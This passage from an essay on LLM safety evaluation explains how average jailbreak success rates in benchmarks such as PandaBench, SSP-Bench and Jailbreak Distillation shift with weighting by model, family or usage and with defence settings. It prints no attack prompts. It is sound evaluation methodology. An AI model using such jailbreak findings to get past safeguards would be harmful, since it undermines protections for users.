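All three pooled rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 8.0% is the chance of failure if someone picks one of these ten systems at random and sends it one of the test prompts. The 5.0% describes a typical family, and the 3.0% describes a typical conversation if the prompts resemble what people ask. Quoting the 8.0% as the failure rate of "today's chatbots" would be misleading because it mostly reflects one base model that few people use.

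Weighting by use doesn't always lower the rate. If one version of A with a 13% failure rate had 60% of the use and B had 5%, with the other five versions of A unused and C, D and E unchanged, the pooled rate would be 9.2%.

Shared base models also weaken claims about generalisation. If a defence works on ten unrelated families drawn at random, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 26% of families. These ten systems contain only five families, so if the defence works on all of them, that limit rises to 45%. To lower it, the evaluator would have to show that the defence works on a sixth family, not on a seventh version of A.

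### What published averages represent

PandaBench, a large benchmark of jailbreak resistance, includes more models from some families than others. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models in *PANDAGUARD*, including 16 from the Qwen family and nine built on Llama. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time on average.

Qwen supplies a third of the models but doesn't distort the average failure rate much. The published rates average 8.1% when each model counts equally and 7.7% when each of the 11 families does. Qwen models failed more often than most (11.5%) and Llama models less often than average (6.4%), so the two groups partly offset each other. Leaving out Qwen would lower the per-model average to 6.5%.

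Weighting models by how much they are used could matter more, though Shen and colleagues don't do this. If OpenAI's four models handled 70% of conversations and the other 45 models shared the rest equally, the average would be 4.3%. If DeepSeek's three models handled 70% instead, the average would be 9.9%.

A family average can also hide large differences. Attack success against individual Qwen models ranged from 3% to 26%. The seven Qwen3 models averaged 17%, while the nine older ones averaged 7%. An evaluator who wants to know about current Qwen models therefore can't substitute older ones, even though models in the same family may often make similar mistakes.

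The 8% is also an average over ten defence settings, nine with an added defence and one without. With no added defence, the average is 12%. One of the 49 models under test, Llama 3.1 8B, also generated prompts for the attack methods that needed a model. The benchmark is useful for comparing models and defences under the same conditions, but its average doesn't estimate how often deployed chatbots fail.

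The averages from the three benchmarks are far apart.

| Benchmark | Systems | Largest family | Average failure rate by system | By family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaBench | 49 | 16 Qwen | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| *SSP-Bench*, safety | 14 in the main results | 4 Google | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| *Jailbreak Distillation*, most models broken | 10 | 3 built on Llama | 81.8% | not available |

The choice of systems explains only a small part of these gaps. GPT-4o appears in all three benchmarks, and its failure rate was 2 to 3% in PandaBench, 32% in *SSP-Bench* and over 60% in *Jailbreak Distillation*. The GPT-4o versions may differ, but the prompts differ far more. PandaBench includes many attacks that rarely work, whereas *Jailbreak Distillation* keeps the ones that worked best on its development models.

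The mix of ages and sizes also makes the *SSP-Bench* average hard to interpret. Its 14 systems include GPT-4o and a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model alongside much newer releases, so the average doesn't describe the systems people were using at any one time. The mix does suit the study's purpose, which was to test whether rankings from older benchmarks hold up on new prompts.

A benchmark team can't foresee every use of its results, but it can publish each system's failure rate, base model and exact version. Readers can then apply their own weights, as they can with the published PandaBench figures.
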